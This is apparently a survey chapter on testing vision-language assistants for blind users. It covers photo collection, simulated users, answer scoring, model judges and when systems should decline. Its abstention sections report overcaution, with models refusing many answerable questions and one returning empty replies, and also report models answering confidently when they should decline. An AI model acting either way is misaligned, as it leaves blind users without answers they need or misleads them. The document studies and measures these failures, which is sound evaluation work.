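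In about 18% of the published pictures, the object was out of view or the paper lay blank side up. Similarly, roughly 20% of real VizWiz photographs don't show what the person was asking about. A sighted person imitating a blind photographer would seldom photograph the back of a bank statement by accident.

Props also make answers easier to mark. The tester knows the dose printed on the fake prescription, so nobody has to guess the right answer from a blurred picture. But a few fake pill bottles cannot represent the thousands of designs on sale, and a person photographing a prop has no real question about it.

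Staged photographs still need a privacy check. The photographers produced 1,176 images, but Tseng and colleagues released only 1,028 because the other 148 showed the photographers' own personal information.

Photographs of ordinary objects are simpler to commission. Hong, Gandhi and colleagues (2022), in *Blind Users Accessing Their Training Images in Teachable Object Recognizers*, had 12 blind people photograph products at home, while a laptop camera and smart glasses let the researchers follow what they were doing. Taking the pictures is quick, and blind participants in an earlier study they cite needed an average of 65 seconds to take 30 photographs of an object. It is harder to find enough people. Hong and colleagues compare six studies with blind adults, including their own. Five had 14 participants or fewer and the other had 52, all well short of the 116 needed in the previous section's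 worked example.

Commissioned photographs can easily be better than the ones the finished product will receive. Hong and colleagues used an app that told people when a photo was blurred or cut off the object, and people took fewer cropped pictures as a result. A tester should give that kind of help only if the finished product will give it too. The tester should also keep every attempt, because keeping only the last photo would hide the failures before it. In the survey by Garg and colleagues, 54 of the 86 people said they usually needed two or three photos to get the information they wanted.

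Many of Hong and colleagues' participants found the work tedious, which is another reason to ask for a few pictures from many people.

### Sighted stand-ins

Sighted people are easier to recruit, and researchers use them both to produce inputs and to rate answers. Kim, An and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?*, relied partly on sighted people for both. They started with street photographs taken by people with impairments, then kept only those that sighted annotators could make out and that contained at least five detectable objects, which excluded much of what makes such photographs difficult.

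GPT-4o mini wrote the requests that a blind pedestrian might make about each scene, and 24 sighted people removed the unnatural ones. The two people who judged each request agreed only 62% of the time. Blind participants later checked the quality of the requests, but this would not add any that were missing.

Kim and colleagues say they used stand-ins because recruiting enough blind people was impractical and collecting preferences from them in real time on the street raised safety concerns. Stand-ins are a reasonable way to try out a procedure but a poor basis for an accuracy figure, because a sighted person has to guess how badly to aim the camera or what a blind person would want to know, and the test then measures those guesses.

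### Synthetic corruptions against real flaws

ImageNet-C is a standard test made by adding 15 kinds of corruption, each at five strengths, to photographs from ImageNet. To check whether it predicts performance on real flaws, Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari plotted 90 models' accuracy on ImageNet-C against their accuracy on flawed photographs taken by blind people.

For each percentage point gained on ImageNet-C, accuracy on the real photographs rose by only about 0.56 points. The figure was 0.69 for pictures that were too bright and 0.42 for blurred ones. A developer whose model improved by 30 points on ImageNet-C, from 40% to 70%, could therefore expect a gain of about 17 points on the real photographs.

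Models trained with methods designed to improve robustness did no better on the real photographs than their ImageNet-C scores predicted (−0.2 points on average), while models trained on more data scored 4.6 points higher than predicted.

The two sets of photographs also show different objects in different settings, so the shallow slope does not prove that software blur looks unlike real blur. Brightness is a useful check. The average gap between ImageNet-C's over-bright pictures and the real over-bright ones was 32 points, almost the same as the 31.6-point gap between ordinary ImageNet pictures and blind people's clean photographs. Most of the difference was evidently there before anyone changed the brightness.

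Across all flaws the average gap was only 9.5 points, probably because severe artificial damage lowers the ImageNet-C scores to about the level that unfamiliar scenes and real flaws produce together. Two tests can be equally hard for different reasons, so a developer who fixes the problem in one may not have fixed it in the other. ImageNet-C also has no rotated or badly framed pictures, although bad framing is the most common flaw in blind people's photographs.

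Damaging pictures with software is still a good way to isolate a cause, since the tester can compare the same picture with and without the damage. Chen (2026), in *Telling Is Not Seeing*, blurred photographs at eight levels and showed them to 14 models. Accuracy fell in all of them, and in seven it fell about as much as it did for sighted people shown the same blurred pictures. A developer can run a check like this with little effort after every change to a model. A model that fails on mildly blurred pictures will probably fail on real inputs too, but passing is weak evidence that it will cope with them.

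### Telling a model that it has low vision

Chen's results suggest that testers cannot replace the pictures with an instruction such as "You have low vision", which researchers call a persona. Chen gave the 14 models clean photographs along with a persona describing blurred sight, and the persona had no effect on what any of them recognised. The strongest persona described 20/940 vision, meaning that the person sees at 20 feet what most people see at 940. People who viewed equally blurred pictures did no better than chance, while the models named 84% to 98% of the objects correctly.

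Chen asked three of the strongest models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, to estimate how accurately people with each level of sight would name the objects. Their estimates showed 80% to 98% of the real loss of accuracy from blur, but the models did not apply this information when they answered as the person.

In the reading test, the persona changed the models' answers but did not make them accurate. Chen gave the three models the eye-test results and diagnoses of 56 real people with low vision and asked each model to read sentences as that person would. Gemini stopped reading within one line of the stated eye-chart score for 50 of the 56. But people with macular disease, which damages the centre of the retina, can often identify single letters at sizes too small for them to read sentences. All three models read smaller print than the people with macular disease could. A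 developer relying on such a persona might wrongly conclude that a user could read a label.

*Diagnosing Vision Language Models' Perception by Leveraging Human Methods* (2025), an earlier test of colour blindness, reports that models told they were colour-blind continued to answer as people with normal colour vision do. The newer models Chen tested did change their answers, but when told they were red-blind, Gemini gave the right pattern in only 2 of 20 trials and Claude in 7, and both usually gave the pattern for green-blindness. Changing the colours in the picture worked far better than describing the condition.

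Differences between groups also disappeared in the personas' answers. In one of Chen's comparisons, all 19 deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers preferred two-line subtitles to three-line ones, compared with 14 of 27 hearing English speakers. Every persona preferred two lines, whichever group it described.

Chen used short personas, and richer ones might do better. Some comparison groups were also very small; the one in the blur test had only four people. Real data did help. After seeing ten of a viewer's own choices about where to break subtitle lines, the models predicted that viewer's other choices about as well as a simple statistical rule given the same ten. But a tester who has to collect real choices first saves little by simulating the rest.

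### Simulated customers and real ones

Simulated users are common in tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks over several turns of conversation. In a test called τ-bench, the agent works in customer service and a language model plays a customer who wants, for instance, to return an order. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues replaced the simulated customer with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and used GPT-4o as the agent throughout.

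They used 18 shopping tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. At the hardest level the agent had failed in all five runs with a simulated customer, and at the easiest it had succeeded in all five. To measure how well the simulation predicted results with real people, they calculated

calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |sᵢ(people) − sᵢ(simulated)|

Here sᵢ is the agent's success rate at difficulty level i, and wᵢ is that level's share of the tasks people completed. An error of zero would mean the simulation was right at every level.

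| Group | Success with real people | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

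Because of how the researchers chose the tasks, the simulated success rate averaged exactly 50%. This was almost the same as the real rate for speakers of Standard American English, so a tester who checked only that group's average would think the simulation worked. The simulated rate was more than ten points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English, and nearly 17 points too high for the oldest of them, though that group had only 22 people. The differences in success between countries were not statistically significant.

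Some of the calibration error is probably chance. An agent that fails a task five times in a row may still have a real success rate above zero, so it would do somewhat better with people even if the simulation were perfect. But chance affects every group, so it does not explain why the error was so much larger for one dialect than for the other.

The simulated customers used polite phrases such as "please" in 39.2% of their turns, about twice as often as the real ones. Seshadri and colleagues also examined 45 failed conversations from each group and blamed the customer alone in 62.2% of those with real customers, compared with 40.0% of those with simulated ones. Real people misunderstood instructions or left things out. An agent for the public has to handle these mistakes, and a developer who tested only on simulated customers would see too few of them.

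*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, of 451 people and 31 simulators on 165 tasks. On a 100-point index of how closely they resembled real users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while people compared with one another scored 92.7. The simulators tended to give all the details at once and to change course quietly after an agent's mistake, where people would object. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also reports a large gap between 24 simulators and real users in coding and writing tasks.

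The people in both customer-service studies were playing roles the researchers had assigned, so customers with real problems may differ from the simulated users even more. Simulated users can expose an agent that fails in easy conversations, but estimating how well it serves a particular group still requires human users.

### Why a wrong product name can pass

Once the model has answered, the cheapest way to mark it is to count the words its answer shares with a reference answer. Suppose the reference is "a can of sliced pears on a kitchen counter". The answer "a can of sliced peaches on a kitchen counter" shares eight of its nine words and scores 0.89. The answer "Del Monte pears" shares one of its three words, and that word covers one of the reference's nine. A common formula combines the two shares:

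score = 2 × (1/3 × 1/9) / (1/3 + 1/9) = 0.17

The wrong answer scores more than five times as high as the useful one. A participant in the survey by Garg and colleagues, whose husband was very allergic to peaches, described this same confusion of pears with peaches.

For *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People*, Xu and colleagues (2024) paid people with experience of describing images for blind users to answer 600 VizWiz questions in detail, which took 3.9 minutes per question. They compared some of these answers with those of GPT-4V and an early Gemini model. On ROUGE, which measured word overlap with the crowd's short answers, Gemini scored 0.19, the human experts 0.06 and GPT-4V 0.04. The experts and GPT-4V scored lower because they wrote more. A marking program based on GPT-4 reversed the order, with 0.76 for GPT-4V, 0.71 for the experts and 0.63 for Gemini.

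A better scoring formula would not solve the problem if the reference caption is vague or wrong. Garg and colleagues found that crowd workers' captions varied in detail and in whether they named the right product. If the reference reads "a can of food", a caption that names the wrong food can still match.

### Marking product, brand and variety

Garg and colleagues avoided this problem by recording each product's type, brand and variety themselves. A second researcher checked every entry.

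The marking rules allowed different words for the same thing, such as "soda" and "soft drink", and minor spelling mistakes, but not changes that would matter to the buyer, such as grilled chicken for fried, or a 12-pack for a 12-ounce can. Four researchers first marked the same 200 captions to see whether they applied the rules the same way. Their agreement was 0.859 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, so they divided up the rest and discussed the doubtful cases.

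A caption passed only if all three parts were right. A tester could instead report each part separately, and could also distinguish a missing detail from a wrong one, as in these examples from their survey and test:

| Product | Answer | Product type | Brand | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beans | "Beans" | Right | Missing | Missing |
| Great Value kidney beans | Tomato soup, with the right brand | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
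| Chewy Lemonhead & Friends candy | Lemon Head candy | Right | Incomplete | Missing |

All three answers fail, but after the first the person knows to ask again, while the second could lead them to add the wrong food to a meal. Survey participants encountered missing information more often than invented information, so a single failure rate would combine common errors that are a nuisance with rarer ones that are dangerous.

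### What blind raters can judge

Testers who want to involve blind people often ask them to rate answers. Huh and colleagues had 20 blind and low-vision people and 20 sighted people rate answers written by the experts and by two models, GPT-4V and Gemini. Some of the sighted raters saw the photograph, and some of the blind raters received a short description of it.

The blind raters gave answers from every source high plausibility scores, averaging 0.84 out of 1 overall. Sighted raters who could see the photographs rated Gemini's answers significantly lower for correctness than the others. The blind raters' scores therefore did not reflect which answers were correct. In interviews, they said that detail made an answer more believable and that expressing uncertainty made it less so. Gemini's answers were short but seldom expressed doubt. A developer who used these plausibility ratings to choose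 between models would be rewarding a confident tone.

The models in the study are old, but this finding is about people, so it is less likely to be out of date. It may overstate the problem somewhat because the raters could not handle the objects. However, participants in Hong and Kacorri's study had the products in front of them and still missed about half of the errors.

Blind raters are the right people to judge whether an answer is useful. They marked GPT-4V down for describing a shirt's surroundings when asked about its colour, and for repeatedly mentioning blur that had not prevented an answer. Sighted people who rated without seeing the photographs were not a good substitute, because they were less inclined than blind raters to believe incorrect answers and more tolerant of extra detail.

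Kim and colleagues first had six blind and low-vision people rate sample directions and explain what they wanted, such as distances in steps or metres instead of general warnings about cars. They then had 25 sighted people score a larger set, but only on what they could check against a picture, such as whether an obstacle really was on the left. The researchers did not ask the sighted raters how frightening the directions would be to follow, because a sighted person cannot answer that for a blind person.

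Blind participants can also show how often an error would go unnoticed. To measure this, the tester needs to give them some answers that the tester knows are wrong and count how many they catch. Asking them how plausible an answer sounds does not measure how often they would miss an error.

### What a model judge adds

Marking thousands of answers by hand is slow, so many testers have a language model do it. Of the four automatic measures that Huh and colleagues tried, only the one based on GPT-4 agreed even moderately with human ratings. Garg and colleagues decided against a model judge because of evidence that such judges can be too lenient about slightly wrong product descriptions. Zhou and colleagues found similar leniency in customer service, where GPT-5.1 rated the agent's overall performance 18% of the rating scale higher than people did.

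Leniency raises every score, but it raises the worst ones most. Let a be the true accuracy, m the share of right answers that the judge fails, and f the share of wrong answers that it passes. The score it reports is

reported score = a × (1 − m) + (1 − a) × f

Suppose a judge marks 2% of right answers wrong and 20% of wrong answers right. GPT-4.1's accuracy in the product test was 98.5% on clean photographs and 74.9% on flawed ones. With this judge, the measured accuracy would be 96.8% and 78.4%, and the gap would shrink from 23.6 points to 18.4.

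A tester can correct for this by marking a random sample of the answers by hand, estimating m and f from it, and solving the equation for a:

a = (reported score − f) / (1 − m − f)

The sample has to include enough wrong answers to estimate f, and the people marking it by hand need to know what was in each picture. It should also cover clean and flawed photographs separately. A wrong answer about a blurred photograph of a can is often believable, and if the judge passes more wrong answers for flawed photographs than for clean ones, a single correction for all the photographs would still leave the flawed ones with too high a score.

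## Testing whether a system declines to answer when it should

In the product test by Garg and colleagues, answering that a label was unreadable scored no better than naming the wrong brand. A model scored this way does best by always guessing, which is dangerous for a blind person checking a medicine. A useful test credits a system for declining unanswerable questions and also counts the answerable questions it declines.

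### Four measures of abstention

Suppose a tester puts 100 questions to an assistant, 60 of them answerable and 40 not, with these results:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 answerable questions | 44 | 11 | 5 |
| 40 unanswerable questions | 0 | 15 | 25 |

Any answer to an unanswerable question counts as wrong, because the picture does not support it. Four measures describe the assistant's behaviour:

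coverage = questions answered / all questions = 70 / 100 = 70%

error rate among answered questions = wrong answers / questions answered = 26 / 70 = 37%

abstention precision = unanswerable questions declined / all questions declined = 25 / 30 = 83%

abstention recall = unanswerable questions declined / all unanswerable questions = 25 / 40 = 63%

A developer can make recall, precision or the error rate look good at the expense of the others. A system that declines every question has a recall of 100%, and one that declines only a single, completely black photograph has a precision of 100%. A system may have a low error rate just because it answers only the easiest questions.

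### When a system should answer

Let a right answer earn 1 point, declining earn 0 and a wrong answer cost c points. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × c

This is more than 0 when p(1 + c) > c, so the system should answer only when

p > c / (1 + c)

C. K. Chow worked out a version of the trade-off between answering and declining for pattern recognition in 1970. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points, and declining scores 0. The system should then answer only if its chance of being right is above a threshold, which is 50% when c = 1 and 90% when c = 9. For example, suppose an assistant identifies a box as ibuprofen and has a 70% chance of being right. If c = 1, answering scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average, so it should answer. If c = 9, the average is 0.7 − 2.7 = −2 points, so it should decline.

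Changing c can turn a system's score from positive to negative. The assistant in the table gave 44 right answers and 26 wrong ones, which is worth 18 points at c = 1 and −190 at c = 9, where it would have done better to decline every question. A tester should therefore fix c before seeing any results. They should probably use several values, because mistaking one medicine for another does far more harm than mistaking the color of a sock.

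### Six models and 230 unanswerable questions

Besides having people rate long answers, Huh and colleagues tested in 2024 whether models abstain when they should. They gave six models 600 VizWiz questions, including 230 for which the crowd workers' majority answer was "unanswerable". Each model answered once under default conditions and once with an added instruction that described unanswerable questions, such as those where the image is too blurred or the text is not visible, and told the model to abstain from them. The models are long out of date, but few later experiments show the trade-off so clearly.

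The paper reports that GPT-4V had a recall of 0.82 on the 230 unanswerable questions, so it declined about 189 of them. It declined 47% of all 600 questions, or about 282. The other 93 or so were answerable, which means it declined about a quarter of the 370 answerable questions.

| Model | Unanswerable declined, default (of 230) | Unanswerable declined, instructed | Answerable declined, default (of 370) | Answerable declined, instructed |
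|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 189 | 202 | 93 | 134 |
| Gemini | 32 | 117 | 10 | 63 |
| LLaVA | 32 | 170 | 10 | 76 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 97 | 193 | 41 | 107 |
| BLIP-2 | 37 | 168 | 29 | 114 |
| InstructBLIP | 23 | 166 | 13 | 146 |

(Rounding in the published rates means that each count could be off by a few.)

By default, Gemini answered 198 questions that it should have declined. The instruction made every model decline more questions, both those it should have declined and those it should have answered. Whether it helped therefore depends on c, the harm of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a correct one. For Gemini, the instruction produced 85 more correct abstentions and 53 more needless ones. If Gemini would have answered all 53 correctly, the instruction helps overall when 85c > 53, or when c is above about 0.6. GPT-4V made only 13 more correct abstentions and 41 more needless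 ones, so c has to be above about 3. These thresholds are probably too high, since the models would have answered some of the needlessly declined questions incorrectly.

Another table in the paper contradicts these rates. It shows GPT-4V admitting failure on 59% of the unanswerable questions, not 82%, and on 38% of the answerable ones, not 25%. The rates used here are at least consistent with one another.

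Precision also depends on how many of the questions are unanswerable. GPT-4V's precision was 0.66 on a set where 38% of the questions were unanswerable. If only 5% were unanswerable and the model behaved in the same way, its precision would be about 0.15, meaning that roughly six of every seven refusals would be needless. A tester can avoid this problem by reporting the share of questions declined separately for answerable and unanswerable questions, as in the table.

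### The experts disagreed with the labels

Expert describers also wrote long answers for Huh and colleagues. The experts answered 99 of the 230 questions labelled unanswerable and declined 61 of the other 370. They therefore agreed with the labels on 440 of the 600 questions (131 unanswerable and 309 answerable), or 73%, which matches their accuracy in the paper's results table. The figure in the paper's text is 52%, which may be a slip, since the 309 answerable questions alone are 51.5% of the total.

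Even 73% is modest. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, it comes to about 0.42.

Some of the disagreement comes from majority voting. A blind person asked for the names of all the spices in a cabinet. Several crowd workers answered "unanswerable", which became the recorded answer, but others listed celery salt, oregano and Mrs. Dash, and so did the expert. Crowd workers spent an average of 36 seconds on each question and experts almost four minutes, so the experts had more time to make out a label. In other cases the experts declined because they did not recognise an object that someone else might have identified from the same picture.

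A vague question can also have several right answers. *BLaVe-CoT* (Cheng and Ruan, 2025) gives the example of a photograph sent with the question "What is this?" One annotator answered "table" and another answered "headphone", and both objects were in the picture.

Scored as if they were a model, the experts have an abstention recall of 0.57 and an accuracy of 73%, compared with GPT-4V's accuracy of 77%. With labels this uncertain, a difference of a few points between two systems is very weak evidence that one is better, so these scores don't show that GPT-4V judged the photographs better than the experts did.

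A tester can keep all ten crowd answers and report results separately for the clear cases. In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) selected unanswerable VizWiz questions for training only if at least seven of the ten workers had called them unanswerable. Staged props would remove more of the doubt, but someone must still decide whether each label is legible.

The tester must also decide how to mark a hedged answer, such as "the label is blurred, but this looks like Grolsch beer". Huh and colleagues counted a response as an abstention if any sentence in it said that the model could not answer, so some of GPT-4V's 93 "needless refusals" probably contained a useful guess. Other researchers count a specific guess as an answer no matter how much doubt the response expresses. Hedged answers should have their own category, because a blind user may well want both the guess and the warning.

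### Newer models on blind people's photographs

In October 2026, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Contrast*, tested nine small open models on 512 VizWiz questions, 166 of them labelled unanswerable. They were studying contrastive decoding, a way of reducing hallucination in which software compares the model's predictions with and without a usable image and favours words that the image supports. They found that this comparison tends to cancel an instruction to abstain, because the instruction usually affects the predictions more when the image is missing or damaged. Their remedy scores each possible next word as

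score = g + w × (c − r)

Here g is the log-probability given the question, the photograph and the instruction to abstain, c is the log-probability without the instruction, and r is the log-probability given the question alone. (This c is not the cost of an error.) The weight w controls the strength of the comparison. Only g includes the instruction, so the subtraction can't cancel it.

These are the results for the five models the paper reports in detail. The points use the answering rule with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, and each pair shows the default first and the new method second.

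| Model | Unanswerable declined (of 166) | Answerable declined (of 346) | Points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 39 → 133 | 3 → 117 | −31.4 → −24.2 |
| LLaVA-Mistral | 42 → 150 | 7 → 199 | −45.7 → −9.0 |
| MiniCPM-V2.6 | 18 → 126 | 1 → 97 | −28.6 → 2.5 |
| InternVL3.5 | 18 → 95 | 1 → 41 | −38.1 → −34.0 |
| Qwen3-VL | 27 → 129 | 1 → 88 | −6.6 → 5.0 |

By default, the models declined between 11% and 25% of the unanswerable questions, and all five scored below zero, worse than a program that declined every question. With the new method, only MiniCPM-V2.6 and Qwen3-VL scored above zero, and LLaVA-Mistral declined more than half of the answerable questions. At c = 9, even Qwen3-VL would score about −176 points per 100 questions. Some of these losses come from the scoring, which depends on whether a model's answer matches the crowd's wording.

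Much of the improvement probably comes from the instruction itself. Zhang and colleagues tested it without the rest of the method only on photographs of food, where it accounted for most of the gain in two of the five models. In a third model it worked better than the full method, and in MiniCPM-V2.6 it made the results worse. Changing the instruction's wording moved scores by up to nine points.

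The nine models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The researchers He and Chen tested three commercial models from 2025 and 2026, but on ordinary photographs. They had a language model write questions about the photographs, kept those whose wording gave little clue to whether they were answerable, and had another model check the unanswerable ones. The final test has 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable questions. The models answered the questions directly and then, separately, classified each one as answerable or unanswerable.

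| Model | Unanswerable declined when answering directly | Unanswerable identified when asked to judge | Answerable wrongly rejected when asked to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.9% | 89.4% | 9.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.5% | 96.7% | 23.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.6% | 98.7% | 61.6% |

None of these models is its maker's strongest, and the question-writing process favoured hard cases. Still, the difference between the first two columns is very large. GPT-5.4-mini could evidently distinguish most unanswerable questions from answerable ones, but it seldom acted on the distinction unless asked. Claude Haiku 4.5 detected nearly all the unanswerable questions partly because it rejected most questions, answerable or not.

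A test that mentions the option of declining therefore measures something different from one that does not. *HalluPrism* (2026), another study that uses VizWiz questions, tells models to reply "unanswerable" when the image is too unclear. That is reasonable if the finished product gives the same instruction. A developer should test with the exact prompt the product will use, because a model that can recognize an unclear photograph may not decline to answer unless it is prompted to.

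### Tests with artificial unanswerable questions

Blind people sometimes accidentally ask questions that their photographs can't answer. Most abstention tests use questions that were deliberately made unanswerable. This is cheaper and makes the labels more certain, but the results may not apply when a user asks about a blurred photograph of a medicine box.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 sets of text questions. Some sets contain naturally occurring problems, such as search queries based on a false belief. Three others contain mathematics and science problems from which the researchers deleted the information needed to solve them. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, and the reasoning models often gave a definite final answer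 after expressing doubt in their working. The test is worth repeating with photographs and today's leading models, which reason at length before answering, because *AbstentionBench* has no pictures and its models date from 2025 or earlier.

*VisionTrap* (Saadat, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) paired 300 pictures of impossible or fictional things, most of them made with AI, with unanswerable questions such as how Zeus generates electricity. LLaVA, an old open model, declined about 97% of these questions, but it also declined about 97% of 1,000 ordinary, answerable ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined about 60% of the unanswerable questions and 15% of the answerable ones, so LLaVA would have seemed the more careful model if the test had included only unanswerable questions.

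Another method is to remove the picture altogether, but the results can be hard to interpret. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that for 46% of 4,751 questions, at least one of five commercial models gave the right answer without the picture. Guessing explains the successes on multiple-choice and yes/no questions, but for 17.5% of the other, open-ended questions, at least one model was also right. GPT-5.5 returned an empty reply to 79% of the questions without a picture, and the paper rightly does not count these as abstentions. The model also returned nothing for 38% of questions that did come with a picture, and someone using a screen reader could not tell what an empty reply meant.

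Manufactured questions can also contain accidental clues. In the TUBench dataset, the tables paired with unanswerable questions have blanked-out cells. When He and Chen trained a small classifier on the images alone, it identified the unanswerable cases more than 99% of the time. A model could do equally well by detecting blank cells.

In *Dr. No* (November 2026), Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues tried to change when a model declines to answer by adjusting its internal activity, without changing its weights. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into thousands of simpler features, and looked for features that were more active when the model correctly declined than when it correctly answered. While the model processes a new question, their software strengthens the features linked to declining and weakens those linked to answering. The adjustment is stronger if the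 features linked to declining are already active.

They tested this on UNK-VQA, a set of questions that its makers rendered unanswerable by altering the picture or the wording:

| Method, on LLaVA 1.6 | Answerable questions right | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 37.5% | 33.2% |
| Instruction to abstain | 6.1% | 93.8% |
| Model checks its own answer | 30.4% | 48.5% |
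| Feature steering | 31.5% | 50.3% |

The instruction nearly stopped this model from answering at all. Steering balanced answering and declining better, but it performed only slightly better than having the model check its own answer. Hasanov and colleagues warn that steering's effects may be uneven for inputs unlike those they used to find the features, and recommend checking abstention across groups of users before any high-stakes use.

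The tests differ most in where their unanswerable questions came from:

| Test | Input | Source of the unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Huh and colleagues | Blind people's photographs | Arose in real use |
| Zhang and colleagues, VizWiz part | Blind people's photographs | Arose in real use |
| He and Chen | Ordinary photographs | A model wrote questions that the photographs could not answer |
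| Kirichenko and colleagues | Text only | Mixed; some made by deleting information |
| Saadat and colleagues | Mostly AI-made pictures | Artificial |
| Hasanov and colleagues, UNK-VQA part | Altered pictures or questions | Artificial |

### Why a threshold chosen on ordinary photographs can fail

The answering rule uses p, the true chance of being right, but a system has only a confidence score. The score might be the probability the model assigns to its answer, a percentage it outputs when prompted, or the share of repeated attempts that give the same answer. Scores are calibrated if answers scored 90% are right about 90% of the time. Developers usually check this on labelled examples and then choose the threshold that gives an acceptable error rate.

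The check is valid only for inputs similar to those examples. When a box of Sprite Zero is partly out of frame, the visible colours and shapes may match another brand so closely that the model assigns it a high probability. On such photographs, accuracy falls while the score stays high.

Suppose answers above the threshold are right 98% of the time for clean photographs but only 75% of the time for flawed ones. At c = 9, each answer about a clean photograph earns 0.80 points on average, and each answer about a flawed one loses 1.50. If few of the answered questions come with flawed photographs, the overall error rate will stay close to the 2% rate for clean ones.

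The scores can also fail in the opposite direction, dropping for every blurred picture, including those the model reads correctly. The error rate then stays low, but blind users get far fewer answers. To tell the two failures apart, a tester needs the coverage and error rate for each group of photographs, measured at the threshold the product will use. The obvious remedy is to calibrate the scores on photographs from blind users, which requires the kind of collection described in the previous section.

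He and Chen provide some evidence that abstention methods can work poorly on datasets they weren't tuned on. They built several detectors of unanswerable questions on one small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, tuned them on their own dataset and tested them on two others. The figures below are the probability that a detector rates a random unanswerable question as more likely to be unanswerable than a random answerable one, so 50% is no better than chance.

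| Detector | He and Chen's own test | TUBench | UNK-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among ten sampled answers | 69.4% | 53.5% | 51.3% |
| Classifier on the model's first-word scores | 90.7% | 57.1% | 55.6% |
| He and Chen's method, Rep2Act | 93.0% | 57.2% | 57.7% |

Both of the better detectors lost most of their usefulness on the outside datasets. This is a severe test, because the new questions had different pictures and were unanswerable for different reasons. Neither dataset consists of blind people's photographs, so the table does not show how much the detectors' performance would drop on those.

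The training data for Rep2Act could teach a model to refuse any photograph that looks like a blind person took it. Besides their own dataset, He and Chen used 1,703 answerable questions from a science quiz and 1,703 unanswerable ones from VizWiz, so every photograph by a blind person in this added data was paired with a refusal. They excluded these examples when training the explicit decision to answer or decline, which reduces the risk. But none of their tests includes answerable photographs from VizWiz, so their results don't show whether the problem occurred.

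Thresholds for text may also help on one kind of question but not another. Hasanov and colleagues chose theirs using made-up mathematics problems. On other mathematics problems, the combined score for answering and abstaining rose from 71.1 to as much as 76.1. On questions that require piecing together facts from several passages, the same approach did not improve on the unaltered model's score of 61.1.

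A shift in inputs can also improve a model's results. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Gemma-3 almost never declined questions about food, whichever of four instructions it received. On VizWiz it responded to the instruction, and its combined score for right answers and correct abstentions was 12 points higher than with ordinary contrastive decoding. A developer who had tested only the food photographs would have wrongly concluded that the instruction was useless for this model.

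### What out-of-distribution detectors can add

An out-of-distribution detector scores how unlike the training data an input is. Some compare the model's internal representation of the input with those of known examples, and the simplest check whether the model assigns a low probability to its best answer. A detector could flag photographs unlike those used to check the confidence threshold. The product could then require higher confidence before answering, try rotating the picture, or send the question to a person.

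But a question about an unfamiliar picture may still be answerable. The detector might flag a can photographed sideways because it is unlike anything in the training data, even though the label is legible. It might also pass a sharp, well-lit photograph of the back of a medicine box because it looks familiar, even though the dose the user asked about is on the front.

Declining every flagged picture would also concentrate the refusals on blind users. Suppose a detector flags 1,000 of their photographs and the model would have answered 750 correctly. Declining them all prevents 250 errors but loses 750 right answers. If a right answer scores one point and a wrong answer loses c points, declining leaves users 500 points worse off at c = 1 and 1,500 points better off at c = 9. A detector might therefore be useful for photographs of medicines, where a wrong answer can do serious harm, but a nuisance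 for groceries.

A developer can test whether a system declines too often by using flawed photographs that people have managed to read, such as the 1,130 in the product test by Garg and colleagues. If the detector flags most of them and the system declines to answer whenever a photograph is flagged, it will refuse many questions that a person could have answered.

### Wrong answer, refusal or another photograph

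A confident error is usually worse than a needless refusal because blind users often don't notice errors, whereas a user who gets a refusal knows they still lack the information. This is the main reason to set c well above 1 when a mistake could injure someone.

The argument against frequent refusals is that they burden users, although the answering rule gives declining a value of 0. A blind person who gets no answer can't just look at the tin, as a sighted person could, and may have to wait for help or show a private letter to a stranger. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues coded abstentions in their diary study only for questions they judged answerable from the photograph, so most or all of the app's refusals were apparently unnecessary.

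The rule can allow for this. If declining is worth v points, the system should answer when

p > (c + v) / (1 + c)

When declining leaves the person stuck, v is negative and the system should answer more readily. At c = 9 and v = −0.5, the threshold falls from 90% to 85%. At c = 1, it falls from 50% to 25%.

One way to check for needless refusals is to ask the declined questions again and tell the model to guess. *JMed48k* (2026) did this with questions from Japanese medical licensing exams after removing their images. GPT-5 had declined 260 of them. When told to guess, it answered 250 and got 25% right, against about 20% expected by chance. At that accuracy, declining is the better choice whenever a wrong answer loses more than a third of the points a right one gains. If a photo assistant got 80% of its declined questions right when tested this way, its threshold for answering would be too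 high for everyday questions.

A system that declines can also tell the user how to take a better photograph. This makes v positive, because declining then offers a chance of a right answer a few seconds later. If that chance, minus the effort involved, is worth half a point, the threshold for answering rises to 75% at c = 1 and 95% at c = 9. The more often the guidance works, the more often declining is justified.

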